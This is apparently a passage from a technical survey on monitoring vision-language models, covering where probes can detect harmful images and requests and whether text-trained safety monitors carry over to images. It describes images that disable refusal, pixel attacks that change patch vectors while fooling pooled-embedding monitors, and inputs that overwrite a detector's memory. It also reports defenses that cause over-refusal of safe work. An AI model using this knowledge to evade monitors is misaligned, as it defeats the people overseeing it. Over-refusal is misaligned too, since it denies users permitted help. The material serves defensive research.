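A linear connector W with LLaVA-1.5's widths would have 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, so it can have full column rank, though training doesn't guarantee it. If it does, the best possible linear probe is equally good on the connector's input h and its output z. Trained probes may still differ, because most training methods penalize large weights. If the connector shrinks some direction of h a hundredfold, a probe on z needs weights a hundred times larger in that direction, which the penalty discourages. A gap between probes on either side of such a connector therefore comes from how the probes were trained and the precision of the arithmetic, and isn't evidence that the connector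 lost information.

### MLPs, averages and merged tokens

With an MLP as the connector, the data processing inequality still holds, but the linear equivalence fails in both directions. For example, an MLP with a single input h can have two hidden units, GELU(h) and GELU(−h). Their difference is exactly h, so the MLP can pass h on unchanged. Their sum is close to the absolute value of h when h is not near zero. Suppose hostile inputs have values of h near 3 or −3 and benign ones have values near 0. A linear probe on the sum can separate them, but no linear probe on h can, because a probe that gives 3 a higher score than 0 gives −3 a lower one. However, if the connector outputs only the sum, it erases the sign of h, and a monitor reading that output cannot recover it.

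When vectors are averaged over patches, a linear connector preserves the equivalence because it turns the average encoder vector into the average visual token. An MLP generally doesn't map one average to the other. Suppose one image has two patches with values 3 and −3, and another has two patches with value 0. Both average 0 at the encoder, but after the MLP, the sum feature averages about 3 for the first image and 0 for the second. A probe on averaged visual tokens can thus beat every detector that reads averaged encoder vectors. The inequality still holds, because the average was only part of what the encoder supplied, but a comparison between places can turn out to be a comparison between ways of averaging.

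Some connectors also reduce the number of tokens. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes a module that merges each 2 by 2 block of patches through a two-layer MLP into one vector of 2,048 numbers, leaving 64 visual tokens. If each of the four incoming vectors has more than 512 numbers, the block contains more numbers than the output can hold. Any continuous map, including an MLP, must then give some different blocks the same output. This may be harmless, because real images may fill only a small part of the space of possible encoder outputs, and the blocks that share an output could be ones that never occur. Researchers have to measure how much connectors lose on real images.

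### When the danger depends on both the image and the request

The hardest combined hazard for a monitor is an exclusive-or, where the hazard exists only if exactly one of two conditions is true. For example, a user might send a photograph of a blood sugar meter with a request to persuade a relative to take something. Let A = 1 if the reading is dangerously high and 0 if it is dangerously low. Let B = 1 if the request is about insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and 0 if it is about a sugary drink.

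| Reading | Request | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sugary drink | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Low | Insulin | 0 | 1 | Unsafe |
| High | Sugary drink | 1 | 0 | Unsafe |
| High | Insulin | 1 | 1 | Safe |

If the two bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the case is unsafe is one half whatever the meter shows. A monitor that reads only the image therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and a better encoder or a larger detector would not change that. The same is true of a monitor that reads only the request. A monitor that has both bits can classify every case correctly.

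A linear probe on the two raw bits has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, whatever its weights. Its score is pA + qB + c, with weights p and q. When the reading is low, the unsafe case scores higher than the safe one only if q is positive, but when the reading is high, this happens only if q is negative. So the probe gets one of these comparisons right and the other wrong, or ties on both. The other two comparisons depend on p in the same way. Computing the product AB somewhere solves the problem, because A + B − 2AB is 1 in both unsafe cases and 0 in both safe ones. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) investigates where language models form verdicts that need both the image and the request.

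Many real combined hazards are easier to detect than an exclusive-or. Zhang and colleagues built groups of four cases by pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the scene and a request to act on it. Asking how to serve spoiled food is unsafe, but asking for a description of it is fine, as are both requests about fresh food. A case is therefore unsafe only if the scene is hazardous and the request is to act on it. A monitor that reads only the image can rank both hazardous-scene cases above the other two. The unsafe case then ties with one benign case and beats two, for an AUROC of (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. Because that looks respectable for a monitor with no access to the request, Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a probe ranked the unsafe case first in its group. A probe that reads only the image or only the request can do this at most 50 percent of the time.

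Linear probes on the last prompt token reached 95.8 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0 percent in SmolVLM2-2.2B. But linear probes still reached 93.0 and 85.9 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran the image and the request through the model separately and joined the resulting vectors end to end, so that the model could not combine the two. A linear probe on joined vectors adds an image score to a request score, which is enough for an "and", since A + B exceeds 1.5 only in the unsafe case. It would fail on an exclusive-or for the reason given above, so an exclusive-or version of this test would be a stricter check on whether the model had combined the image and the request.

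The limit of 0.5 also depends on the coin tosses being fair and independent. In two public benchmarks, the image largely determines the label, and Zhang and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of about 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images without access to the request. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) reduced shortcuts of this kind in its data by adding versions of hateful memes with the image or caption replaced to make them harmless. An attacker can also remove these shortcuts by choosing which image to pair with which request.

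### Information a probe can use

Adding AB to A and B supplies no new information, since anyone with the two bits can multiply them, yet it takes a linear probe from chance to perfection. Mutual information misses this change. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that captures it, called V-information or usable information:

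I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of allowed detectors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error that any of them can achieve from X, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error without X. In the blood sugar case, the best linear probe on A and B can do no better than predict 50 percent every time, so its average error is 1 bit, the same as with no input. The usable information is therefore 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. Once AB is available, the usable information is also 1 bit.

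Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but gives a reader almost none of it until somebody decrypts it. So processing can raise usable information without breaking the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Information can be present in a model and still be nearly useless to a monitor. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard language models, different text prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. In principle, that vector identifies the whole prompt, including any hostile request in it, but this doesn't mean every hostile request is easy to detect there. The theorem doesn't cover images, and coarse rounding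 of the model's numbers can break this guarantee.

A later layer can be a better place to read. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-OneVision 7B on six tasks, such as outlining an object or matching the same point in two photographs. Using simple readouts such as a nearest-neighbor search, they compared the connector's output with the image "values", the vectors that each language-model layer computes from the visual tokens for later tokens to draw on. The best values scored higher on all six tasks, and on point matching the score rose from 36.9 to 46.1. The values depend on the image only through the connector, so they cannot contain anything about it that the connector's output lacked, but the layers had rearranged that information into a form that simple methods could use more easily.

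The size of the gain is less certain, because Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared the best result from all layers and attention heads with a single connector output. Depth also helps only up to a point. For outlining objects, performance peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply.

A monitor on the encoder's output could compute the same features as the later layers by copying those layers, but then it would have to run them too. Otherwise it has to learn equivalent features from labeled hostile examples, which are usually scarce. To measure what a later place adds, a developer can use the method in *Conditional probing* (2021). The developer trains one probe on the early activations with zeros in place of the later ones, trains another on both sets, and compares their errors.

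### Information the model acts on

A model can also hold information in an easily readable form without using it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a particular object was in a picture. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly every scene property tested with close to perfect accuracy, including the colors of objects not mentioned in the question. The models' two highest answer scores, in effect "yes" and "no", contained far less of this information.

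Sometimes a model ignores exactly the information the question asks for. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers about the color, material or shape of objects. They estimate that LLaVA-1.6-7B had encoded the needed evidence in 84.4 percent of its errors, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70.0 percent. Their lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent depend on an assumption about how their probe responds when the object is easier or harder to see.

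Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the picture that a question was about. On 83 examples, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, while the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. Some of this gap results from selection, because Zhang chose examples on which one model's output barely changed. Detecting blur is also easier than recovering the details it hid.

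Only an intervention can show that a model uses a piece of information. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich edited to have three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually answered "two" for both. In about half of such failures, a small nonlinear probe gave the correct count more than 50 percent probability at some middle layer. They then copied the last prompt token's activations from the edited picture's run into the original picture's run, one layer at a time. This had little effect on the answer scores until about layer 21, and the effect more than tripled at layer 27. Copying at earlier layers may have little effect partly because later layers can read the original picture again from its visual tokens. Still, the count that the probe read at a middle layer had little influence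 on the answer from that position.

A linear probe can miss information that a model uses, which is more worrying for a monitor than detecting information the model ignores. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both mismatches in a small vision transformer trained to count shapes. Transplanting certain middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although linear probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but transplanting those activations had no effect. The model is tiny by current standards and the images were black shapes on a grid, so the result shows only that these mismatches can happen. If the first happens with attacks, a hostile image could steer a model through activations in which a linear probe finds almost nothing. If the second happens,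 a probe could raise an alarm about an attack that the model would have ignored, which may be useful to a developer who wants to catch attempts but a nuisance to one who wants to catch only successes.

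## Can a monitor trained on text be reused on images?

Labeled examples of hostile text are plentiful, but labeled hostile images are scarce. A monitor trained on text that also worked on images would save developers most of the work of collecting labeled images. It would have to sit inside the language model, because text never passes through LLaVA's encoder or connector, so a monitor at either place would have no text activations to learn from. The closest text equivalent of the connector's output is the set of vectors in the table that converts text tokens, but that table gives the word "shoot" the same vector in a sentence about a photograph as in one about a murder.

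Whether a text-trained monitor inside the language model can be reused on images depends on how similar the model's activations are when dangerous content is given as an image rather than as text. Researchers have measured this similarity in several ways, but the most popular measure predicts poorly whether a monitor will work.

### Measuring similarity with CKA

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Put one set of activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input, and the other set in a matrix Y, with the inputs in the same order. The two matrices can have different widths. Then subtract each column's average from that column, which is the "centering" in the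 name. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ · ‖Y′Y‖)

where ′ marks the transpose and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. An entry of Y′X is far from zero when a column of X and a column of Y vary together across the inputs.

Suppose we have four scenes, each as a sentence and as a picture. In the text activations, the first number is 2 for an indoor scene and −2 for an outdoor one, and the second is 1 for a hostile scene and −1 for a benign one. The rows of X are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The pictures produce the same first number, but their second number is always 0. Then:

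- X′X has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(16² + 4²) ≈ 16.5.
- Y′Y has a single nonzero entry, 16, so its norm is 16.
- Y′X also has a single nonzero entry, 16, so its squared norm is 256.

CKA is 256 / (16.5 × 16) ≈ 0.97. The score is nearly perfect even though the image activations contain no information about which scenes are hostile, because the larger indoor-outdoor difference dominates the sums.

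Now take a probe trained on the text activations, which flags any input whose second number is above 0, and apply it to four possible sets of image activations:

| Image activations | CKA with text | Probe's AUROC on images | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the text | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Same, with 10 added to the second number | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The two numbers swapped | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
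| Second number always 0 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0% |

Shifting all the activations by a constant, rotating them, or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be unaffected by rotations because two training runs of the same network can put the same information in different neurons. With CKA they could match corresponding layers of such networks, which earlier scores had failed to do. But a probe reads particular activation values, so any of these changes can alter its output when it is reused without a stitch that has learned to undo them.

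The standard version of CKA can also be high for unrelated data when there are few inputs and the activations are wide. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) approximate the score for two matrices of independent random numbers, which is P / (P + N + 1) when both have width P and there are N inputs. At LLaVA's width of 4,096, two unrelated sets would score about 0.98 with 100 inputs and about 0.45 with 5,000. Real activations are less random than this, so the inflation should usually be smaller. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of the score, along with a control in which the researcher shuffles the pairing of inputs. They also cite work by Davari and others in which targeted changes moved CKA up or down without altering what the network did.

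*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows mathematically that a small disturbance to the activations lowers CKA at most roughly in proportion to the square of the disturbance's size, so an attack that moves the activations slightly could leave the score almost unchanged.

CKA can still detect differences that don't show up in test scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared copies of a language model that did equally well on an ordinary test but very differently on a harder one. Both CKA and stitching, applied only to the ordinary data, traced the difference to the later layers. But Brown and colleagues point out that CKA ignores how the activations relate to the task. For a monitor, training the probe on text and measuring its errors on images is more informative.

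### The modality gap

The constant shift in the second row of the table has a well-known counterpart in CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA. CLIP's training pulls the vector for a whole image toward the vector for its caption. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that image and caption vectors still occupy separate regions with a clear distance between them, which they named the modality gap. An image can be closer to its own caption than to any other and still be far from all captions.

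Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's outputs to a narrow cone, and to the training objective, which then keeps the cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including too little training and problems in the training data. It also notes that closing the gap after training, for example by shifting one encoder's outputs toward the other's by a constant, can make the model perform worse.

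*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA centers each set of activations, which removes any shift of the whole set. Two sets of activations can therefore have a CKA of 1 and still have a large modality gap between them. Researchers now use "modality gap" for the separation between image and text inputs inside a language model too. The causes may differ, since the language model was not trained with CLIP's objective, but in either case a text-trained monitor's threshold may be in the wrong place for every image.

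### Where visual tokens start to resemble text

In the simplest case, LLaVA's connector would convert each image patch into something like a word, so a text-trained monitor could be applied to visual tokens from the first layer onward. The evidence on whether the connector does this has changed considerably since 2025.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a linear connector to turn the output of a frozen CLIP image encoder into visual tokens for Gemma-2-2b-it, a frozen language model with 26 layers. They measured how closely these tokens resemble text inside the language model using sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on the model's text activations, so an autoencoder should rebuild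 a visual token well only if the token consists of features that text also produces. Across 5,000 examples, the rebuilding error and the number of active features both fell with depth and settled around layer 18. In another 1,000 examples, the descriptions of the strongest features also began to match the content of the image at about that depth. The paper concludes that visual tokens don't match the language model's features in its early layers.

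Two papers from early 2026 found that text and image representations resemble each other in much earlier layers. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the direction that represents a concept such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3's text activations, then searched for an image whose activations pointed the same way. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognizable features of the target animal, activity or season.

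*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens with the activations of words in about three million captions. Earlier methods had compared them with the language model's input or output vocabulary, in which each word has one fixed vector. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, 68 percent of visual tokens had at least one word among their five nearest matches that made sense for the image, compared with 32 and 24 percent for the two earlier methods. This standard was lenient, since one word was enough and it could refer to something elsewhere in the picture.

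They also found that visual tokens in the first layers resemble text from the middle layers, around 8 to 16, more than text from the first layers. The connector seems to deliver something closer to a word's meaning in a sentence than to the word itself. This helps explain the result from Venhoff and colleagues, who compared each visual token with text features from the same layer. It is harder to reconcile with the result from Wybitul and colleagues, who also worked within a single layer. However, they tested one direction at a time, whereas a rebuilding error counts everything in the activation, including anything that all images share and text lacks. A visual token can therefore point in the right direction for "Jupiter" and still be very unlike text overall.

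A probe might therefore work better on visual tokens in early layers if it were trained on text representations from middle layers. This is worth testing because a monitor could then stop an image before most of the language model had run. However, these studies covered objects and activities, and a token that resembles the word "knife" doesn't show whether anyone is in danger.

### Images can disable refusal

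The safety evidence comes from a different position, the last token of the prompt, where activations can combine information from the image and the request. Chat models learn mostly from text to refuse harmful requests, and adding an image, even a blank one, can stop them from refusing.

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested how adding an image affects a model's safety, using VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests that a model can answer without looking at the accompanying image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91 percent of the requests without images and 61.53 percent with the original images. The rate was still 56.87 percent when every image was replaced with a blank one, but only 5.52 percent when the images were replaced with written captions, so the information in the images was not the main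 cause of the increase.

They then plotted the last token's activations in two dimensions, and inputs with images formed a separate group from inputs without them. To test whether this shift mattered, they estimated it for each request and removed it:

corrected activation = original + α × (text alone − text with a meaningless image)

where α sets the strength. On the original VLSafe inputs, this cut unsafe answers to 3.15 percent, while accuracy on a science benchmark fell from 68.03 to 66.14 percent. The refusal mechanism was evidently still there, and the image had moved the activations to where it no longer worked.

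Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guard*, found a smaller blank-image effect in the same model. Of 100 malicious requests, 15 succeeded as text alone and 34 succeeded with a blank image attached. They argue that the modality gap blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and their two-dimensional plot shows the two groups overlapping once the image is present.

Yet their own defense, VLM-Guard, relies on that distinction. They found a safety direction by comparing the language model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless text requests. When an input with an image scores above zero on this direction, VLM-Guard strengthens that part of the activation, which makes refusal more likely. With VLM-Guard on, only 6 of the 100 malicious requests succeeded when paired with a blank image. The text-trained detector therefore worked on inputs with images, though this test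 didn't measure how often it triggers on harmless requests.

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), Wei, Li and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests when it answers them. They studied three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, using requests whose text was plainly harmful. They sorted inputs into benign ones, harmful ones that the model refused, and harmful ones that it answered ("jailbreaks"). Linear probes on the last token separated all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the jailbreak answers also contained warnings about the risks of what they described.

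They then measured how far each image pushed the model toward answering. The jailbreak direction d is the average activation of jailbreaks minus the average of refusals, scaled to length 1, and the jailbreak-related shift is

s = (activation with the image − activation of the text alone) · d

If an image moves the activation by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then s is 3. The defense subtracts 3 from the first number and leaves the 4, which may contain ordinary information about the image. In middle and deep layers, jailbreaks had larger shifts than refusals, while benign inputs stayed near zero. This also held for images with optimized pixel changes, even though the direction came from a different set of inputs.

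Wei and colleagues showed that probes can detect danger in inputs with images, but they trained their probes on such inputs, so they didn't show that a text-trained probe can do the same. Their results do suggest why one might fail. In ordinary text data, the model refuses nearly every harmful request, so a probe can score equally well by detecting either the harm or the refusal. In a jailbreak, the request is harmful but the model doesn't refuse, so a probe that had learned to detect refusal could miss it. Also training the probe on harmful text requests that the model answered should help.

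When the text of a request is harmful by itself, the system can also avoid the shift by running the text through the language model without the image and applying the monitor there. For a request of thirty tokens, this adds little computation compared with processing the 576 visual tokens, but it can't catch any danger that is in the image.

### Applying a text-trained refusal direction to images

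D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) ran the most direct test of reuse in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, where unsafe content appeared only in the images. They computed a refusal direction by taking the average last-token activation for text requests the model refused and subtracting the average for requests it accepted. They then asked vision-language models to caption safe and unsafe images while amplifying the part of the activation along that direction.

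At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried over to images. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL 8B, layer 19 in InternVL3.5 8B and layer 31 in Gemma 3 4B. But the method also caused many false alarms, with Gemma 3 refusing 96.4 percent of the safe images at layer 10. Activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly toward refusal, apparently because of something that all images add to the activations.

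To remove this shared part, D'Incà and colleagues averaged the activations for plain images in random colors and subtracted that average, μ, from every activation h. For a linear probe with direction d, the effect is easy to work out:

(h − μ) · d = h · d − μ · d

The last term is the same for every image, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of images and the AUROC unchanged and only moves the threshold. The second row of the earlier table shows the same kind of shift, where adding 10 to every score made a perfect ranking useless. The separation score that D'Incà and colleagues report did rise after the subtraction. But that score is based on cosines, which divide by the length of the activation, and a large shared part makes every activation long.

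The threshold strongly affects which images the model refuses. The full method, MARS, strengthens refusal only when the re-centered activation points toward refusal. Without re-centering, Molmo2 refused 99.2 percent of safe images and 97.1 percent of unsafe ones, but with re-centering it refused 7.3 percent of safe images and 68.1 percent of unsafe ones. The next table compares MARS, which uses no hostile images, with SASA, a defense that trains a classifier on multimodal safety data. Each figure is the share of images the model refused to caption.

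| Model | Unsafe, no defense | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS | Safe, SASA | Unsafe, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 1.3% | 43.3% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 7.3% | 68.1% | 15.2% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 78.5% | 2.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 0.6% | 51.1% | 13.7% | 65.1% |

MARS missed fewer dangers and raised fewer false alarms than SASA on Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. The other three models showed a trade-off between the two. Training only on text was therefore not a clear disadvantage here, though a classifier trained on images more like the test set might have done better than SASA.

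These refusal rates are only a rough guide to how a monitor would perform, since strengthening a model's tendency to refuse doesn't always make it refuse. If we treat them as detection rates, Qwen3-VL's figures are far from good enough for the service described earlier, which receives a million images a day, 100 of them hostile. A monitor with those rates would catch about 79 of the hostile images and flag about 22,000 harmless ones each day.

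The right threshold may also depend on the task. Qwen3.5 refused to caption only 0.6 percent of safe images, but with MARS its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the loss to over-refusal. Developers should therefore test the threshold on the kinds of requests their users make.

### Safety neurons that respond to text and images

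A text-trained monitor is more likely to work on images if the model uses the same internal parts to refuse dangerous text and dangerous images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for such parts in ten vision-language models by searching for neurons (here, single numbers inside a layer's computation) that make the model refuse. They first used a probe to narrow about a million candidates to around two thousand. They then replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. Because backup neurons can take over when others are suppressed, they repeated the search for up to three rounds.

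Researchers found between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each model using harmful text, and between 0 and 9 using harmful images with a neutral request. They then silenced each group and showed the models harmful images with a request for the steps of the pictured activity. Silencing the neurons found with text lowered refusal by 20 percentage points on average, and by 32.7 points in Qwen3.5-9B. Silencing those found with images had no consistent effect. So danger that appears only in an image triggers refusal partly through neurons that researchers can find using text alone.

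The sharing is incomplete, because the models still refused many of these images after losing the text neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions, compared with about 5 for text, but their figures for Qwen2.5-VL suggest a smaller contrast. Removing 5 visual directions cut refusal by 33 points, compared with 11 for 5 random directions. Removing 50 cut it by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random directions. The first 5 visual directions therefore account for 22 of the 28 points above the random baseline. Removing 5 text directions cut refusal by only 5 points, which could mean that the method missed much of the text mechanism.

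Words in images activated the text mechanism more reliably than scenes did. Given the same neutral request, InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2 percent of images containing harmful text and 57.8 percent of harmful pictures. A text-trained monitor may therefore work best on requests written inside images, if the model can read them.

### Do the findings conflict?

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the age of the models. The table shows how often they failed to refuse, or gave unsafe answers to, harmful requests with and without a blank image:

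| Model | Test | Text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | 1.9% | 56.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSafe | 0.7% | 38.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VISafe-Eval | 9.3% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | VISafe-Eval | 20.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VISafe-Eval | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | VISafe-Eval | 5.5% | 1.8% |

The tests use different requests and judges, so small differences between rows mean little. But a blank image had a large effect on the LLaVA models and only a small one on the newer models, which it sometimes made safer. A developer shouldn't assume that the failure in LLaVA-1.5 carries over to a current system.

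The studies also measured different things. Liu, Shang and colleagues showed that images shift activations and that LLaVA then refuses less. D'Incà and colleagues showed that a text-derived direction still helps distinguish unsafe images from safe ones after correcting for such a shift. These findings are compatible because a constant shift can make a threshold inaccurate without changing how the images rank.

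The evidence favors Wei and colleagues' view that the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests stays readable when an image is present, at least for plainly harmful text. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the image blurs this distinction, but groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can be well separated in the other 4,094 dimensions, and the probes used all 4,096.

The evidence for reusing a text-trained monitor on images is therefore strongest when the monitor reads the last prompt token, in the middle and later layers, and its threshold is reset on images. All five safety studies read that token, so whether a reused monitor can detect danger at the visual tokens themselves remains untested. The best layer varied between models. D'Incà and colleagues chose it using text data and the plain colored images, which a developer could do without collecting hostile pictures.

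A reused monitor also covers only the kinds of danger in its text data. The refusal directions came from requests that a model should refuse no matter who makes them, such as requests for instructions on theft or fraud. An instruction planted in a screenshot, like "Forward this message to the address below", is hostile only because of who wrote it, so a monitor that uses a direction learned from refused requests is unlikely to flag it.

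## What can a monitor on the encoder's output detect?

A monitor on the encoder's output cannot learn from labeled text, but it runs early and takes little compute. Developers can use the same monitor in every system whose encoder has the same weights, whatever language model follows. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, added a detector of this kind, SafeCLIP, to LLaVA-1.5. The detector took about 0.35 milliseconds per image, while LLaVA alone took 69 milliseconds to produce the first token of its answer.

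### The monitor and the language model may read different vectors

Many detectors built on CLIP use its pooled embedding, the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. CLIP computes this embedding from the summary vector in its last layer. LLaVA-1.5 builds its language model's input from the patch vectors in the second-to-last layer. A monitor that uses the pooled embedding therefore has a different input from the language model, although both inputs come from what is called "the encoder's output".

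The pooled embedding is a good choice for judging what a picture shows, because CLIP was trained to match this vector with descriptions of images. But LLaVA uses the patch vectors, so an attacker can search for pixel changes that alter those vectors enough to change LLaVA's answer while keeping the pooled embedding close to its original value. A monitor that checks only the pooled embedding may miss such an attack.

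Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, found a similar problem in ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine image and text in a further network after the image encoder. One of their detectors measures the average distance from an image's encoder vector to its ten nearest neighbors in a batch of clean images, and flags the image if that distance is large. On Flickr30k photographs, its AUROC was 0.998 for ALBEF and 0.961 for TCL when the attack targeted the image encoder's output. When the attack targeted the combined representation instead, the AUROC fell to 0.548 and 0.329. The figure for TCL is below chance, which means attacked images tended to lie closer to the clean ones than other clean images did. A detector that used several layers, including the combining network, did better, at 0.743 and 0.847.

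Attackers of a system like LLaVA usually care about the text it writes, which comes after the encoder's output. A detector that does well against attacks on CLIP's own output may do much worse against attacks aimed at that text.

### Harmful pictures

SafeCLIP uses the summary vector that LLaVA discards. Zhao and colleagues wrote five short descriptions for each of eight categories, seven harmful and one harmless, and CLIP's text encoder turned each description into a vector. For a new image, SafeCLIP converts the summary vector into the pooled embedding, measures its similarity to every description, and turns the similarities into a probability for each category. It flags the image if any harmful category has a probability above 0.6. SafeCLIP requires no training on labeled images.

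The table shows how often SafeCLIP and a small neural network trained on labeled summary vectors each classified test images correctly. The last column shows how often LLaVA-1.5 avoided giving a harmful description when SafeCLIP was guarding it.

| Images | SafeCLIP correct | Trained network correct | LLaVA-1.5 defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 98.6% | 96.7% | 87.2% |
| Blood | 76.9% | 98.2% | 67.9% |
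| Insulting gestures | 89.5% | 88.5% | 62.3% |
| Alcohol | 97.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| Cigarettes | 88.6% | 84.6% | 64.5% |
| Guns | 77.2% | 82.3% | 65.5% |
| Knives | 68.6% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 93.2% | |

The encoder provides a lot of usable information about what a picture shows. The trained network averaged 88.7 percent, while LlavaGuard, a whole vision-language model built to judge images but not trained on this data, averaged 62.1 percent. Without SafeCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 avoided a harmful description at most 3.2 percent of the time in any category.

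SafeCLIP is better at detecting harmful images than at stopping LLaVA from describing them. It recognized 97.9 percent of the alcohol pictures, but LLaVA still described many of them. When SafeCLIP flags an image, it only adds an instruction to check for harmful content and refuse if necessary, and LLaVA may not follow it. The 0.6 threshold probably explains some of the gap too. A service could block flagged images instead of relying on LLaVA to refuse, but it would also block some harmless ones, since SafeCLIP's false positive rate was 3.2 percent.

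Some of those errors are hard to avoid when the monitor sits on the encoder's output. A knife can appear in a cooking photograph, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and whether the picture is a problem may depend on the request. They tested only unaltered images.

### Text drawn in images

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, built a detector mainly for attacks that put a harmful request in the image as text. JailDAM needs no examples of attacks for training:

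1. GPT-4o converts written content policies into short concepts, about 40 for each category of harm. The concepts for privacy include "data breaches" and "phishing attempts".
2. CLIP turns each concept into a vector. Together, these vectors form a memory bank.
3. CLIP also turns the image and the request into one vector each. JailDAM compares both with every stored concept and converts each set of similarities into positive shares that add up to 1.
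4. An autoencoder, here a network that compresses these lists of shares and then rebuilds them, trains on safe inputs only.
5. JailDAM flags a new input if the autoencoder rebuilds its list badly.

The third step computes

Z = softmax(e · P′ / √d)

where e is the vector for the image or the request, P holds the concept vectors, d is their width, and softmax is the function that produces the shares. For a toy case with three concepts, suppose the autoencoder has learned that safe inputs look like (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and always returns those numbers. A safe input with shares (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) has a mean squared error of about 0.002. An input with shares (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an error of 0.125, so a threshold of 0.01 separates them. JailDAM therefore measures how unusual an input's pattern of similarities is, and a harmless input of an unfamiliar kind could also trigger it.

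JailDAM also changes its memory while in use. For some inputs, it subtracts a weighted sum of the most similar concepts from the input's vector and stores the remainder in place of the least-used concept. This may help it detect new attacks, but it also lets an attacker send inputs that overwrite useful concepts.

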